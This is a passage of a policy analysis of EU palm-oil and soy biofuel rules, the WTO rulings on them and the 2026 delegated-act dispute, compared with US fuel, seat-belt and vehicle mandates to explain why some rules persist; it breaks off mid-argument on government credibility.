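The oil company Total had just converted its La Mède refinery, near Marseille, to run partly on palm oil. It challenged the exclusion of palm oil and lost before France's Constitutional Council in October 2019. A month later the National Assembly voted to postpone the exclusion until 2026, then reversed itself the next day after a public outcry. France also excluded soybean oil in 2022, and Germany excluded palm oil from its quota in 2023.

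Both countries had therefore stopped supporting palm fuel at least seven years before the EU deadline. A national parliament could act without the agreement of 26 other governments. But the French tax later did worse at the WTO than any other part of European palm policy.

### How the Commission identifies a high-risk crop

Since the directive names no crops, somebody had to decide which ones it covers. The Commission did so in March 2019 in Delegated Regulation 2019/807. A crop is high-risk if it meets two conditions. Its worldwide area must have grown since 2008 by more than 1% and more than 100,000 hectares a year, and more than 10% of that growth must have gone into carbon-rich land, by this formula:

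**Share = (forest share + 2.6 × peat share) ÷ productivity factor**

The forest share is the percentage of the crop's new area that replaced forest. The peat share is the percentage on wetland, including peat, and is weighted by 2.6 because draining peat releases 2.6 times as much carbon as felling an average forest. A plantation on forested peat counts in both shares. The productivity factor adjusts for the energy a hectare yields. It is 1 for most crops and 2.5 for oil palm, since a litre of palm fuel needs much less land than a litre of soy fuel.

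The Commission's 2019 report estimated that 45% of new oil palm area had replaced forest and that 23% was on peat. The calculation for palm is:

- 2.6 × 23 = 59.8
- 45 + 59.8 = 104.8
- 104.8 ÷ 2.5 = 41.9, or about 42%

The result is a weighted score, not a percentage of land, and could in principle exceed 100. Here are the scores for five crops, from the same report's figures.

| Crop | Forest share | Peat share | Productivity factor | Score |
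| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil palm | 45% | 23% | 2.5 | 42% |
| Soybean | 8% | – | 1 | 8% |
| Maize | 4% | – | 1.7 | 2.4% |
| Sugar cane | 5% | – | 2.2 | 2.3% |
| Rapeseed | 1% | – | 1 | 1% |

Palm's classification doesn't depend on the contested peat figures, because its score would still be 18% with no peat. Soybean was only two percentage points below the threshold, so fairly small changes in the data or the method could move it above.

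The Commission used some judgement in setting the threshold at 10%. It calculated that at a score of about 14%, emissions from clearing would cancel a typical crop fuel's direct savings, and it chose the lower figure to leave a margin. A small difference in score near the threshold can therefore determine whether a crop keeps all its support or eventually loses it all.

A more basic weakness is that the formula measures where a crop expands but not why. Rapeseed scores 1% because European farmers seldom clear forest to plant it. But if food companies buy palm oil to replace rapeseed oil that has gone into fuel, as the price data of Chen and colleagues suggest, then demand for rapeseed fuel causes some of the clearing for palm, and the formula counts it only against palm.

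The regulation also exempts palm oil with a low ILUC-risk certificate, so suppliers can go on counting fuel made from it. The certificate shows that the oil comes from additional output that does not displace food production. Growers can qualify by raising yields in ways that would not otherwise have been profitable, planting on abandoned or severely degraded land, or being smallholders.

Malaysia, Indonesia and three other palm-growing countries objected at once, asking the EU in April 2019 to suspend the regulation, as Agence Europe's *At WTO, main palm oil producers tell EU to suspend biofuel sustainability* reported. The EU did not, and Indonesia began a formal WTO case that December. Malaysia followed in January 2021.

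### What the WTO panels upheld

The panel in Malaysia's case, DS600, reported on 5 March 2024. According to the European Commission (2024), Indonesia had its own case, DS593, suspended for two months the same day. The panel in Indonesia's case reported on 10 January 2025 and reached very similar conclusions.

WTO members may restrict trade to protect the environment, but they may not use the environment as a pretext for favouring their own producers, and they must apply any restrictions even-handedly. The panels therefore had to judge both the purpose of the EU's rules and how the EU had applied them.

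The EU won on the question of purpose. The WTO panel in the Malaysian case found that the phase-out relates to the conservation of natural resources and is necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Malaysia failed to show that either the 7% cap or the phase-out restricted trade more than necessary, or that the EU should have written the phase-out in terms of performance instead of a product's characteristics. Indonesia proposed eight alternatives, including taxing meat and dairy to reduce demand for animal feed, labelling fuel at the pump and paying Indonesia to preserve its forests, but its argument also failed.

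Shimizu (2026), in *EU*, a legal analysis from the University of Osaka, explains that the panels asked only whether the EU had a reasonable basis for its distinctions. They did not require a figure for how much land clearing European demand causes. This matters because the models' estimates vary so widely that no government could have proved a precise effect. Shimizu expects the standard to make future climate measures easier to defend.

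### What the panels faulted

The EU lost on how it had carried out the policy, in three main respects.

The Commission had classified palm oil using data from 2008 to 2016 and had not reviewed the data in time, so exporters whose growers had since stopped clearing forest could not benefit from the improvement.

The criteria and procedure for the low-risk certificate both had defects, so palm producers could not rely on the exemption the law offered them. The panels found that these defects and the old data together amounted to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries.

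The EU also did not notify other WTO members of the cap, the phase-out or the certificate while these were still proposals, and did not hold the required round of comments.

The French tax fared worse. The panels found that it fell more heavily on palm fuel than on similar fuel from French rapeseed and soy, in a way that protected domestic production. France could still have relied on the environmental exception, but it had not shown that palm oil with a low-risk certificate could qualify for the lower tax.

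One panellist dissented in each case. In the Malaysian report, the dissenter concluded that the phase-out did not have an exclusively legitimate objective and was a disguised restriction on trade. One reason, according to Eco-Business' *In landmark deforestation case, WTO finds EU discriminated against palm oil*, was that the EU appeared to have singled out palm oil even though soybean seemed to pose similar risks.

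### Two accounts of the same ruling

Indonesia presented the outcome as a victory. Jakarta Globe's *Indonesia welcomes WTO's ruling on palm oil biofuel lawsuit against EU* (2025) includes the quotation "We won the WTO lawsuit". In VietnamPlus' *Indonesia calls on EU to implement WTO ruling in palm oil dispute*, the country's trade minister stressed the finding that the EU had discriminated against Indonesian fuel. But a trade official in Geneva said in AFP's *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025) that the panel had found largely for the EU. The European Parliament agrees and adds that the panel criticised procedural failures, not the choice of crops.

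Indonesia is right that the panels found discrimination. The phase-out treats palm fuel less favourably than both European fuel and fuel from other countries, which breaches two of the WTO's basic rules. An environmental exception can excuse such a breach, and the panels held that the phase-out qualified for it in principle. The EU's defence failed only because of the old data and the faulty certificate.

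Parliament's description is therefore the better guide to what the EU has to change. The EU can comply by updating its figures and repairing the certificate, without restoring support for palm oil. But Parliament leaves out the French tax, which the panels found did protect domestic producers. It also understates the procedural faults. Without an updated classification and a usable exemption, the rules would punish growers for what their neighbours did a decade ago.

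### The act of April 2026

The EU and Malaysia agreed on a compliance deadline of 1 January 2026, according to an EU status report published by Taiwan's WTO Center. The Commission missed it by a few months. It adopted a new report on crop expansion on 20 January and opened a four-week consultation the next day, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). On 10 April it adopted a delegated act amending the 2019 regulation.

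The act set the declining path for high-risk fuels, which was due by September 2023 under the 2018 directive. It also corrected the low-risk certificate, and it added soybean to the high-risk list because the new data put soy above the 10% threshold.

Without waiting for the act, Indonesia asked the WTO for permission to suspend trade concessions, which in practice would mean higher tariffs or other barriers against European goods. On 19 March, the EU objected to both the amount and the procedure and asked for arbitration, during which Indonesia may not retaliate. EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026) also records that the EU had offered Indonesia a "sequencing agreement", an agreed order of steps that would protect Indonesia's right to retaliate later.

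In Brussels, however, the argument was almost entirely about soy. Members from several parties attacked the act when Parliament's agriculture committee discussed it on 1 June, Changeur reported in *Biofuels* for Agence Europe. Herbert Dorfmann, an Italian conservative, said nobody would import soy from Argentina or Brazil to make fuel because it wasn't economically viable. Éric Sargiacomo, a French socialist, called the act "nonsense" for penalising European soy because of deforestation in Brazil, and said he had rarely seen the committee so nearly unanimous.

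### Why Parliament objected

On 8 July Parliament voted by 388 to 248, with 24 abstentions, to block the act. An objection needs a majority of all members, about 360 votes, so this one passed with fewer than 30 to spare. HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2026) shows that the vote split mostly along left-right lines. The centre-right European People's Party supplied 159 of the votes in favour, and three groups to its right supplied 174. The Socialists voted 94 to 27 against the objection, the liberal Renew group voted 40 to 14 against, and no Green or Left member supported it. Polish members backed the objection by 48 to 4, and Swedish members opposed it by 17 to 3.

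Biofuels International's *European Parliament rejects delegated act on soybean oil* (2026) calls the act "Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2680", but 2026/2680 is the number of Parliament's procedure.

Parliament's best argument concerns the start date. The 2019 regulation measures expansion "since 2008", while the Commission's new figures for soy start in 2014. Parliament expects soy to "most likely" stay under 10% if the original start date is kept. Parliament is right that the WTO ruling did not require a new start date, since the Commission could have added recent years to the old series. The Commission could answer that data from the early years are weak evidence of the effect of a litre of soy fuel today, and that a delegated act may amend the regulation. Still, when a crop's support depends on the start year, the Commission has to give a good reason for its choice.

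Parliament's argument about double-cropping is harder to follow. Many farmers grow soy and a second crop on the same field in one year, and Parliament maintains that ignoring this overstates soy's expansion and so inflates the share that went into carbon-rich land. But that share is calculated by dividing by total expansion, so if the data overstate only the total, the share comes out too low. A better argument would be that a field producing two harvests a year deserves a higher productivity factor, which would lower soy's score.

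Parliament also objected that growing soy in Europe clears no forest. This overlooks indirect clearing, because food companies that lose European soybean oil to fuel producers will buy other oil. Exempting European soy would make sense for a rule about direct clearing, but such a rule already exists.

Its point about animal feed is stronger. Oil makes up only about 20% of a soybean, and demand for the protein meal is the main reason farmers plant the crop. Soy farming would probably keep expanding even if nobody burned the oil as fuel, although the price of the oil adds somewhat to the incentive to plant.

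The remaining reasons have little to do with emissions. Parliament wants more home-grown protein, since the EU produces only about 6% of the soybeans it uses. It also fears having to import up to 4.8 million tonnes of soybean meal that European plants now make. It estimates that the act would cost soy farmers about €36 million, crushers €120 million and biodiesel producers up to €1.3 billion. By these figures, farmers would bear less than 3% of the cost and fuel producers almost 90%. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Dorfmann's claim that nobody would import soy for fuel, because biodiesel producers could lose that much only if they used a lot of imported soy.

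Four years earlier, Parliament had voted to end support for soy fuel immediately. The 2024 elections had since moved Parliament to the right, and the soy sector could now cite a specific loss.

### After the objection

Parliament asked for a revised act that would keep both the path for palm and the repaired certificate, and it wanted the act "without delay". Sixteen days later, the EU told WTO members that the amendments would not take effect in early September as planned and that it was considering how to proceed, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

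Until a revised act takes effect, the 2019 regulation applies unamended, and palm remains the only high-risk crop. The directive still cuts support for palm to zero by the end of 2030, but there are no yearly steps, so the whole reduction could come at the end. The vote to protect soy also left in place the old data and the defective certificate that palm exporters complained about in Geneva, which helps Indonesia's case for retaliation.

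### What happened to palm fuel

Palm oil imports have been falling even so. Biofuels International gives Commission figures by country for 1 July to 18 October 2026.

| Country | Palm oil imports, tonnes | Change on a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 302,000 | Not given |
| Italy | 196,000 | –29% |
| Spain | 115,000 | Nearly constant |
| Germany | 70,600 | –5% |
| Belgium | About 34,000 | –40% |
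| Denmark | 11,560 | –34% |

These figures cover palm oil for all uses, including food and cosmetics, so they measure fuel use only roughly. The Dutch figure also includes oil that traders ship on to other countries. Imports rose in Greece, Sweden and France, although France had already excluded palm fuel for more than six years. The overall direction is still consistent with national exclusions working, because the EU's own rules did not get stricter during these months.

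The true fall in the fuel's palm content is less certain. The EU counts fuel from used cooking oil double toward several targets, and consumption of that fuel rose from 0.09 to 2.53 million tonnes of oil equivalent between 2011 and 2020. Much of the used oil comes from China, Malaysia and Indonesia. By February 2022 it cost €1,400 a tonne, nearly twice its price two years earlier, and the European Court of Auditors notes that it can cost more than fresh oil. When it does, a dishonest trader can profit by selling fresh palm oil as waste, and inspectors struggle to tell them apart once the oil has been mixed and shipped.

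The auditors regard fraud of this kind as a proven risk, though nobody knows its extent. The Commission has tried since 2016 to abolish double counting in transport, but Parliament and the governments have kept it. They capped fuel from used cooking oil and certain animal fats at 1.7% of transport energy, a figure the Commission did not explain in its proposal or impact assessment. Fuel made from palm oil mills' waste water also counts double, as an advanced biofuel, so the mills would still earn some income from the mandate even after a complete phase-out of palm oil.

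## Why some mandates persist and others are withdrawn

The European Parliament's July 2026 vote protected soy fuel, which farmers, crushers and biodiesel producers supported. Parliament still wanted to phase out palm fuel, which had no such backing. This kind of resistance to change, often called lock-in, has several causes that don't always occur together.

Only protection that the rule created counts as lock-in. American corn growers had allies in the Senate long before any law required ethanol. Their influence helps explain why the ethanol mandate survives, but it is not in itself lock-in. The ethanol plants that investors built because of the mandate are a clearer example of lock-in. A rule can also survive because it works, or because nobody has shown that it doesn't.

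### How a rule comes to protect itself

Sunk investment is money spent on something that has little value for any other purpose, such as an ethanol plant. Nobody can recover the cost of building the plant, so in theory lawmakers should consider only what it will do from now on. But the owners stand to lose the plant's future profits, and it can be worth spending almost that much on lobbying to keep the mandate. Sunk investment also weakens the effect of repeal, because a finished plant keeps running as long as ethanol sells for more than the cost of corn, energy and labour, even at a price too low for anyone to build a new plant.

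The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a minority can win a political fight. Suppose a fuel rule costs each of 100 million drivers $10 a year and earns each of 10,000 producers $80,000. Drivers lose $1 billion in total, and producers gain only $800 million. But hardly any driver will go to a hearing over $10, while a producer with $80,000 at stake has good reason to join a trade association. A mandate tends to increase this imbalance in motivation over time, because it adds producers and raises what each has to lose.

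Some technologies offer increasing returns, meaning that they become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can entrench the worse of two options. People choose one after another between technologies A and B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds an amount *r* to its value. Someone who would otherwise value A at *a* and B at *b*, with *a* the larger, chooses B once

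**B's adopters − A's adopters > (a − b) ÷ r**

If people who prefer technology A value it at 10 and technology B at 8, and each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they choose, even these people will choose B once it leads by more than 20 adopters. Their choices then increase B's lead. A mandate can create the initial lead by requiring people to adopt B.

Arthur's model is about technologies, but in 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that rules and institutions behave similarly. They cost a lot to set up, officials and companies learn to work with them, and everyone plans on them continuing. Pierson thought the effect was stronger in politics than in markets, partly because no competitor can drive out an inefficient law. If the technology is locked in and the rule is not, lawmakers can repeal a fuel mandate without much resistance, but people will go on using much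 the same fuel.

Procedure also protects existing rules. Repealing an American law usually takes a committee's approval, a majority in the House, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for each stage where someone can block a change. Most veto points existed before the rule did, and they protect good and bad laws alike. They strengthen the other mechanisms, because a rule's beneficiaries need to win at only one stage to keep it.

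Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics. A policy can reinforce itself by making its defenders richer and better organised, or undermine itself by imposing losses on organised groups and disappointing former supporters. Skogstad (2017), in *Policy Feedback and Self-Reinforcing and Self-Undermining Processes in EU Biofuels Policy*, finds both effects in the EU between the late 1990s and 2015. Biofuel policy had several purposes from the start, so it could lose support for one purpose and keep it for another. Skogstad also traces both effects to EU procedure, especially the need for agreement among several institutions and the reviews built into the law. This fits the dispute over the crop cap, in which a scheduled land-use study gave critics a chance to challenge the policy and the need to compromise then weakened what they won.

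### How ethanol gained its defenders

Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005. It required 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006, rising to 7.5 billion in 2012 (a US gallon is about 3.8 litres). Most of this was corn ethanol. Oil companies put up little resistance because the volumes were too small to threaten their profits and the same law freed them from an older requirement to add oxygen to petrol. In 2003, supporters of a planned ethanol mandate had defeated a Senate proposal to let the government suspend it temporarily if it would harm the economy or environment. Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00203* records the vote as 60 to 35. The 2005 law allows a waiver on those grounds only if the harm is severe.

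By early 2007 producers were making more ethanol than the 2005 law required. Corn prices and farm incomes were rising, and that December Congress raised the requirement to 36 billion gallons by 2022, of which corn ethanol and other "conventional" fuels could supply up to 15 billion. Food companies, livestock farmers, oil companies and environmental groups had campaigned together against the mandate and lost. The law's early success strengthened the case for expansion, as did expensive oil and worries about imports.

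Congress set renewable fuel volumes for the next 15 years two months before Searchinger's paper on land clearing came out, whereas the EU was still negotiating its 2009 directive when the paper appeared. Skogstad argues in *Renewable Fuels Policies in the European Union and the United States* that this timing helps explain why the two policies developed differently.

Critics won some environmental conditions in 2007. Conventional biofuel from new plants had to produce 20% lower emissions than petrol, counting significant emissions from indirect land-use change, but the law exempted fuel from existing plants. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, proposed a method for calculating emissions under which neither corn ethanol nor soy diesel would have qualified. Ethanol producers and corn growers challenged the method, EPA revised its model, and both fuels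 qualified under the final rules in 2010. By 2016 ethanol's share of the petrol market had more than doubled to 10%, and the number of ethanol plants had nearly doubled.

The 2007 law also required large volumes of cellulosic fuel, made from straw, grasses and wood, which nobody was producing commercially. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025) shows that EPA set the conventional volume below the statutory level in five years between 2014 and 2021, but returned to 15 billion gallons each time. EPA cut the 2022 cellulosic volume from 16 billion gallons to 0.63 billion. *Do big goals lead to bad policy* argues that the unrealistic cellulosic goals led to weak policy design. The same Congress and agency were responsible for both fuels, so veto points can't explain the difference. Corn ethanol had an industry that stood to lose from cuts, but it was also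 much easier to make.

### The dispute over corn ethanol's emissions

Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, estimated how the standard's 2007 expansion affected American land between 2008 and 2016. They compared what happened with a scenario in which producers made only the ethanol the 2005 law required, 5.5 billion gallons a year less. They estimated that the extra demand raised corn prices by about 31% (95% interval 5% to 70%), increased the area planted with corn by 2.8 million hectares, and increased total cropland by 2.1 million hectares. Much of the new cropland came from the Conservation Reserve, a programme that pays farmers to keep land under grass.

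Ploughing grassland releases carbon from the soil. Lark and colleagues estimate the total loss, including carbon that retired fields would have stored, at 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is 637 grams per litre of ethanol, or 29.7 g/MJ, when spread over 30 years of production at 20.8 billion litres a year. Nitrous oxide from extra fertiliser raises the total to 38.7 g/MJ. EPA had projected in 2010 that domestic land-use change would store a little carbon (–3.8 g/MJ). Lark and colleagues replaced that value, and the corresponding ones in California's estimate and in GREET, a model from Argonne National Laboratory, with their own.

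| Starting estimate | Corn ethanol, original, g/MJ | With the new domestic figure, g/MJ | Compared with petrol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPA | 73.2 | 115.7 | +24% |
| California | 71.0 | 104.7 | +12.5% |
| GREET | 53.6 | 90.3 | –3% |

The often-quoted 24% therefore depends on EPA's other figures too, including 30.1 g/MJ for land clearing abroad. Without that, the total would be 85.6 g/MJ, 8% below petrol. EPA's original finding that ethanol met the 20% threshold was also fragile. If domestic land-use emissions were zero, ethanol would save only 17% on EPA's figures.

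The US Department of Agriculture's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) objects mainly to the PNAS paper's estimate of soil carbon losses. If ploughing 4.4 million acres released 320 million tonnes, each acre lost about 73 tonnes. An acre would have to gain nearly 5 tonnes a year to store that much in 15 years under grass, but the department's own model uses 0.4. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues had already answered similar criticism in *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022). They noted that owners re-enrolled 36% of expiring reserve land, so much of it had been grass for longer than one contract. But the department calculates that even 30 years under grass would imply a gain of 2.4 tonnes a year, six times its own rate.

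Other critics question the data. In *Response to comments from Lark et al*, Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) note that 27% of the observations behind the soil estimates come from two studies in Canada, where soils are colder. Two of these critics work at the laboratory that maintains GREET, and an ethanol trade association hosts their paper, but their point about Canadian soils is fair. They also fault Lark and colleagues for estimating price effects over 2006–2010 and land use over 2008–2016. Lark and colleagues say that using all the years would have made the price effect somewhat larger, which would strengthen the result the critics dispute.

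If USDA is right about the soil and Lark and colleagues are right about everything else, the soil's contribution falls from 29.7 to about 2.4 g/MJ. On EPA's other figures, ethanol would then emit about 5% less than petrol, or 15% less if the study also counted some fertiliser emissions twice, as the critics maintain. With GREET, which assumes far less land clearing abroad, the saving would be about 32%. The evidence that corn ethanol is worse than petrol is therefore much weaker than the evidence against palm diesel, and this helps the ethanol mandate survive independently of lock-in.

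It is also unclear how much ethanol use the mandate causes. In a 2018 report to Congress, EPA concluded that environmental harm from land-use change was probably due at least in part to the mandate. In *Biofuels and the Environment* (2025), EPA tried to separate the mandate's effects from those of other causes, such as market conditions. It found that the mandate had only a modest effect on biofuel use and therefore a modest negative effect on the environment. USDA disagreed with that report too, according to Biofuels Digest's *EPA publishes third RFS impact report but USDA disagrees with assessment* (2025). If EPA is right, repeal would bring only modest benefits. Lark and colleagues similarly expect that lowering the required volumes might have less effect now that companies have built plants and established markets.

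### Failed repeals and record volumes

In February 2015, Senators Pat Toomey, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, introduced a bill to end the corn ethanol requirement while keeping the requirements for advanced fuels. It died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Corn Ethanol Mandate Elimination Act of 2015* (2015). That October they tried to attach the proposal to an oil export bill, and the Senate Banking Committee voted it down 15 to 7. Fuels America's *Attempt to kill RFS fails in the Senate* (2015), from a coalition of biofuel groups, called this a major rejection. Biofuels Digest was less sure, because the oil bill was itself controversial. A 2017 House bill to repeal the whole mandate had 67 cosponsors, all Republicans, but ProPublica's *Renewable Fuel Standard Elimination Act* (2017) lists no action after it was referred to a subcommittee. Members introduced six similar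 bills in other Congresses.

The latest attempt to reconsider the mandate began in January 2026, when House leaders left year-round sales of E15, petrol with up to 15% ethanol, out of a funding bill and set up a council of members to re-examine the mandate and help oil refiners. The president of the National Corn Growers Association said growers were "disgusted, disappointed and disillusioned", according to Farm Policy News' *Congress Creating Ethanol Task Force After Year Round E15 Deal Fails* (2026). But in May the House passed a separate bill that would let more ethanol be sold by allowing E15 year-round, and would change the exemptions for small refineries.

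Olson's account fits drivers, who rarely notice what the mandate costs them. It fits refiners less well, because they are wealthy, organised and strongly opposed. Livestock farmers, food manufacturers and carmakers also oppose the mandate. It has therefore created powerful opponents as well as defenders, and when neither side can win outright, the veto points keep the existing law in place. Exemptions may also reduce the pressure for repeal. EPA ruled on 191 petitions from small refineries in August and November 2025, and a refinery that hopes for an exemption has less reason to spend money fighting for repeal.

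The volumes set by statute ran through 2022, and EPA has set them since. Its April 2026 rule requires 25.82 billion gallons for 2026 and 25.98 billion for 2027, up from 22.33 billion for 2025. *RFS Final Rule* (Neeley 2026) gives totals of 26.81 and 27.02 billion, which include part of the volume that small refineries were exempted from in earlier years. These are records, but far below the 36 billion Congress had planned for 2022.

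Both years keep 15 billion gallons for conventional fuel. This is the amount left after subtracting the advanced fuel requirement from the total, not a separate quota for corn. EPA (2026) expects the supply of conventional fuel to fall short of this amount and says suppliers can fill the gap with extra advanced fuel. Since EPA expects most of the growth in feedstock to be soybean oil, the old corn volume now supports soybean growers too. If vegetable oils are as interchangeable as Chen and colleagues found, it also adds to the pressure to clear forest for palm.

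The reaction to the rule reflects sunk investment. American biodiesel production had fallen by a third in 2025, and many plants had shut down or were running far below their previous output. Neeley quotes the industry's lobbyist as saying that producers were eager to bring 7 billion gallons of existing capacity "up to speed". Owners of idle plants had a reason to demand a larger mandate as well as to defend the old one. *EPA Finalizes Record-High 2026–2027 Renewable Fuel Standard Volume Obligations* (2026), by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports concern that the higher volumes could push up diesel prices, so drivers may bear some of the cost.

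EPA justified the renewable fuel volumes mainly by energy independence and support for rural communities. The law also requires EPA to consider climate change, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each factor. In June 2025 a federal appeals court found that EPA, in setting the 2023–2025 volumes, had "disregarded the results of its own literature review without adequate explanation" on climate change. The court sent the rule back to EPA but left it in force, according to the Congressional Research Service. When a mandate has several purposes, evidence that it fails at one may only lead its defenders to emphasise another.

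### The oxygen requirement

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required petrol in the smoggiest American cities to contain at least 2% oxygen by weight from 1995, to make it burn more cleanly. Refiners could meet the rule with ethanol, but outside the Midwest most used MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether), which was cheap and easy to ship by pipeline. MTBE is about 18% oxygen, so refiners had to make it roughly a ninth of the fuel.

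MTBE leaks from underground tanks, dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly. Even tiny amounts make water smell and taste of turpentine. In 1996 MTBE contamination led Santa Monica, California, to close wells that had supplied about half its drinking water. In 1999 an expert panel appointed by EPA recommended that Congress drop the oxygen requirement, and the National Research Council concluded that oxygen additives did little to reduce smog, which was the requirement's goal.

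California asked EPA for an exemption from the oxygen rule in 1999, and EPA refused in 2001. Several states banned MTBE themselves, which left ethanol as the obvious way to comply and gave corn growers more reason to defend the rule. MTBE producers wanted protection from lawsuits over polluted water, and a dispute over that protection helped defeat an energy bill in 2003. Congress repealed the rule in 2005, nine years after the Santa Monica closures, although a separate winter requirement for some cities remained.

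Repeal became possible because ethanol producers got a new mandate in return. By 2002, oil and ethanol trade groups had agreed on a package that would drop the oxygen rule and guarantee a volume of renewable fuel instead. This guarantee became the Renewable Fuel Standard. According to Lark and colleagues, the 2005 volumes were roughly what refiners would have needed anyway to replace MTBE under the oxygen rule. Congress expanded the new mandate two years later.

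### The seat-belt interlock

From August 1973, American regulators required new cars to have either automatic protection, such as airbags, or an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Carmakers had pressed for the interlock as an alternative to airbags, and almost all chose it.

Drivers hated the seat belt interlock, and many had it disconnected. A bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could keep a car from starting. In October 1974, a little over a year after the rule took effect, Congress barred regulators from requiring interlocks and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. A warning light and buzzer replaced the interlock.

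The seat-belt interlock mandate was withdrawn even though it wasn't counterproductive. Surveys found that drivers of 1974 cars, which had the interlock, wore belts about twice as often as drivers of 1973 models. Congress acted quickly because the annoyance was obvious to millions of people, while nobody could identify the particular lives the device had saved. Carmakers also had little reason to defend a device that angered their customers. Regulators still cannot require an interlock, even though modern sensors could avoid many of the old faults.

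### California's zero-emission quota

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required the largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. In late 1995 an expert panel told the board that advanced batteries would not be ready in time. In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003.

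The board loosened the rule several more times, letting very clean petrol cars and hybrids count toward much of the quota. In 2002, carmakers won a court order that temporarily blocked the rule. General Motors eventually took back its EV1 electric cars and crushed most of them. Few companies in the 1990s made enough money from the quota to defend it, and the board could change the rule without the state legislature's approval.

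As batteries improved, the board tightened the rule again in 2012. In 2022 it required all new cars sold in California to be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids by 2035. By then the quota benefited a wealthy company, Tesla, which earned credits for its electric cars and sold the surplus to other carmakers. Battery and fuel-cell cars passed 10% of new sales in California in about 2021, 18 years after the original deadline. The first quotas therefore came too early, but permanently repealing them in 1996 would have discarded a rule that later became workable. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission California needed to enforce the 2022 version, and the state sued.

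### Comparing the four cases

| | Renewable Fuel Standard | Oxygen requirement | Seat-belt interlock | California's vehicle quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First strong sign of trouble | 2008, estimates of land clearing | 1996, polluted wells | Autumn 1973, drivers' complaints | Late 1995, report on batteries |
| Withdrawn or loosened | Not withdrawn | 2005 | October 1974 | March 1996 |
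| Time taken | 18 years so far | 9 years | About 1 year | A few months |
| Who gained from the rule | Corn and soybean growers, biofuel producers | MTBE and ethanol producers, corn growers | Carmakers, as an alternative to airbags | Few firms at first, later makers of electric cars |
| Visibility of the harm | Low, since estimates depend on models | High once wells closed | Very high for every driver | High for carmakers, low for the public |
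| What replaced it | Nothing | A renewable fuel mandate | A light and a short buzzer | Looser quotas, then stricter ones |
| Counterproductive? | Disputed for emissions | Little benefit to air, harm to water | No | No, but too early |

The two fastest corrections were to rules with few committed defenders. Visible harm probably helped, but California's board changed its quota within months even though the public saw little harm from it. The board could act alone, and the companies that bore the cost were large and well organised. The Renewable Fuel Standard, by contrast, has organised defenders and many veto points, and researchers can estimate its harm only with disputed models. The early exclusion of palm oil in France and Germany also fits this pattern, because each country could act alone.

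Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. The interlock had both very visible drawbacks and weak defenders, so either could explain its quick end. The oxygen requirement and the Renewable Fuel Standard are not independent cases, because withdrawing the oxygen requirement helped to create the standard. The timings also depend on a judgement about when the evidence became strong. Measured from EPA's 2018 report instead of Searchinger's paper, the delay for the Renewable Fuel Standard is eight years, shorter than for the oxygen requirement.

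These mandates are also famous because something dramatic happened to them. Lawmakers may have quietly corrected many others, and harmful ones may survive because nobody has studied them, so the table can't show how often mandates become locked in. To find out, researchers would have to list every technology mandate from some period before looking at the outcomes, and then follow each one.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. The interlock shows that quick withdrawal doesn't mean a rule was failing at its purpose. California's quota shows that regulators can loosen a mandate and later tighten it. The oxygen requirement shows that a mandate can be withdrawn even when its beneficiaries are well organised, although Congress had to offer them a new mandate in exchange.

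## What credibility is and when a correction damages it

When Congress dropped the oxygen requirement, it gave ethanol producers a new mandate, mainly to win votes. Protecting companies when policy changes can also be defended on principle, because companies that lose money on one mandate may refuse to invest for the next. This argument is about credibility, the degree to which people act on a government's announced rule because they expect the government to keep it, or to change it only in the way it announced. A company that builds a refinery to meet a quota treats the quota as credible, whether or not the quota is a good idea.

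### Trust in the rule, the goal and the procedure

People can trust a government to keep a particular rule, to keep the goal behind it, or to follow a known procedure when it makes any change. A government can lose one of these kinds of trust and keep another.

When California dropped its early quotas for electric cars in 1996, companies that had prepared for 1998 could no longer rely on the rule. But the state kept its goal and later set much stricter quotas, so a company that had bet on the goal was right, but many years early. With American ethanol, the rule has been more dependable than the goal. The requirement for conventional fuel has survived, but EPA now justifies the programme mainly on grounds other than the climate. Companies that took the climate goal seriously invested in cellulosic fuel, but EPA cut the required volume for 2022 by 96%.

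The EU has kept both its renewable fuel goal and its 2030 end date for palm, but it still hasn't set the yearly steps due in 2023, so palm traders cannot rely on the procedure. Postponing the duties on high-risk AI similarly weakened trust in the AI law's dates.

### Why a fuel company might doubt a promise

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out once people have acted on it. For example, a patent encourages somebody to invent a drug, but once the drug exists, patients would be better off if anyone could copy it. This problem, called time inconsistency, can arise even if the government is honest and learns nothing new.

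For a fuel plant, the argument goes like this, with invented numbers:

1. The government wants a fuel that nobody would make without support. It promises a rule under which drivers will pay €30 million a year for one plant's output.
2. The plant costs €100 million and has no other use, so the company can't recover the money after building it.
3. Running the plant costs €20 million a year. That leaves a margin of €10 million, or 10% of the investment, and the company needs 8%.
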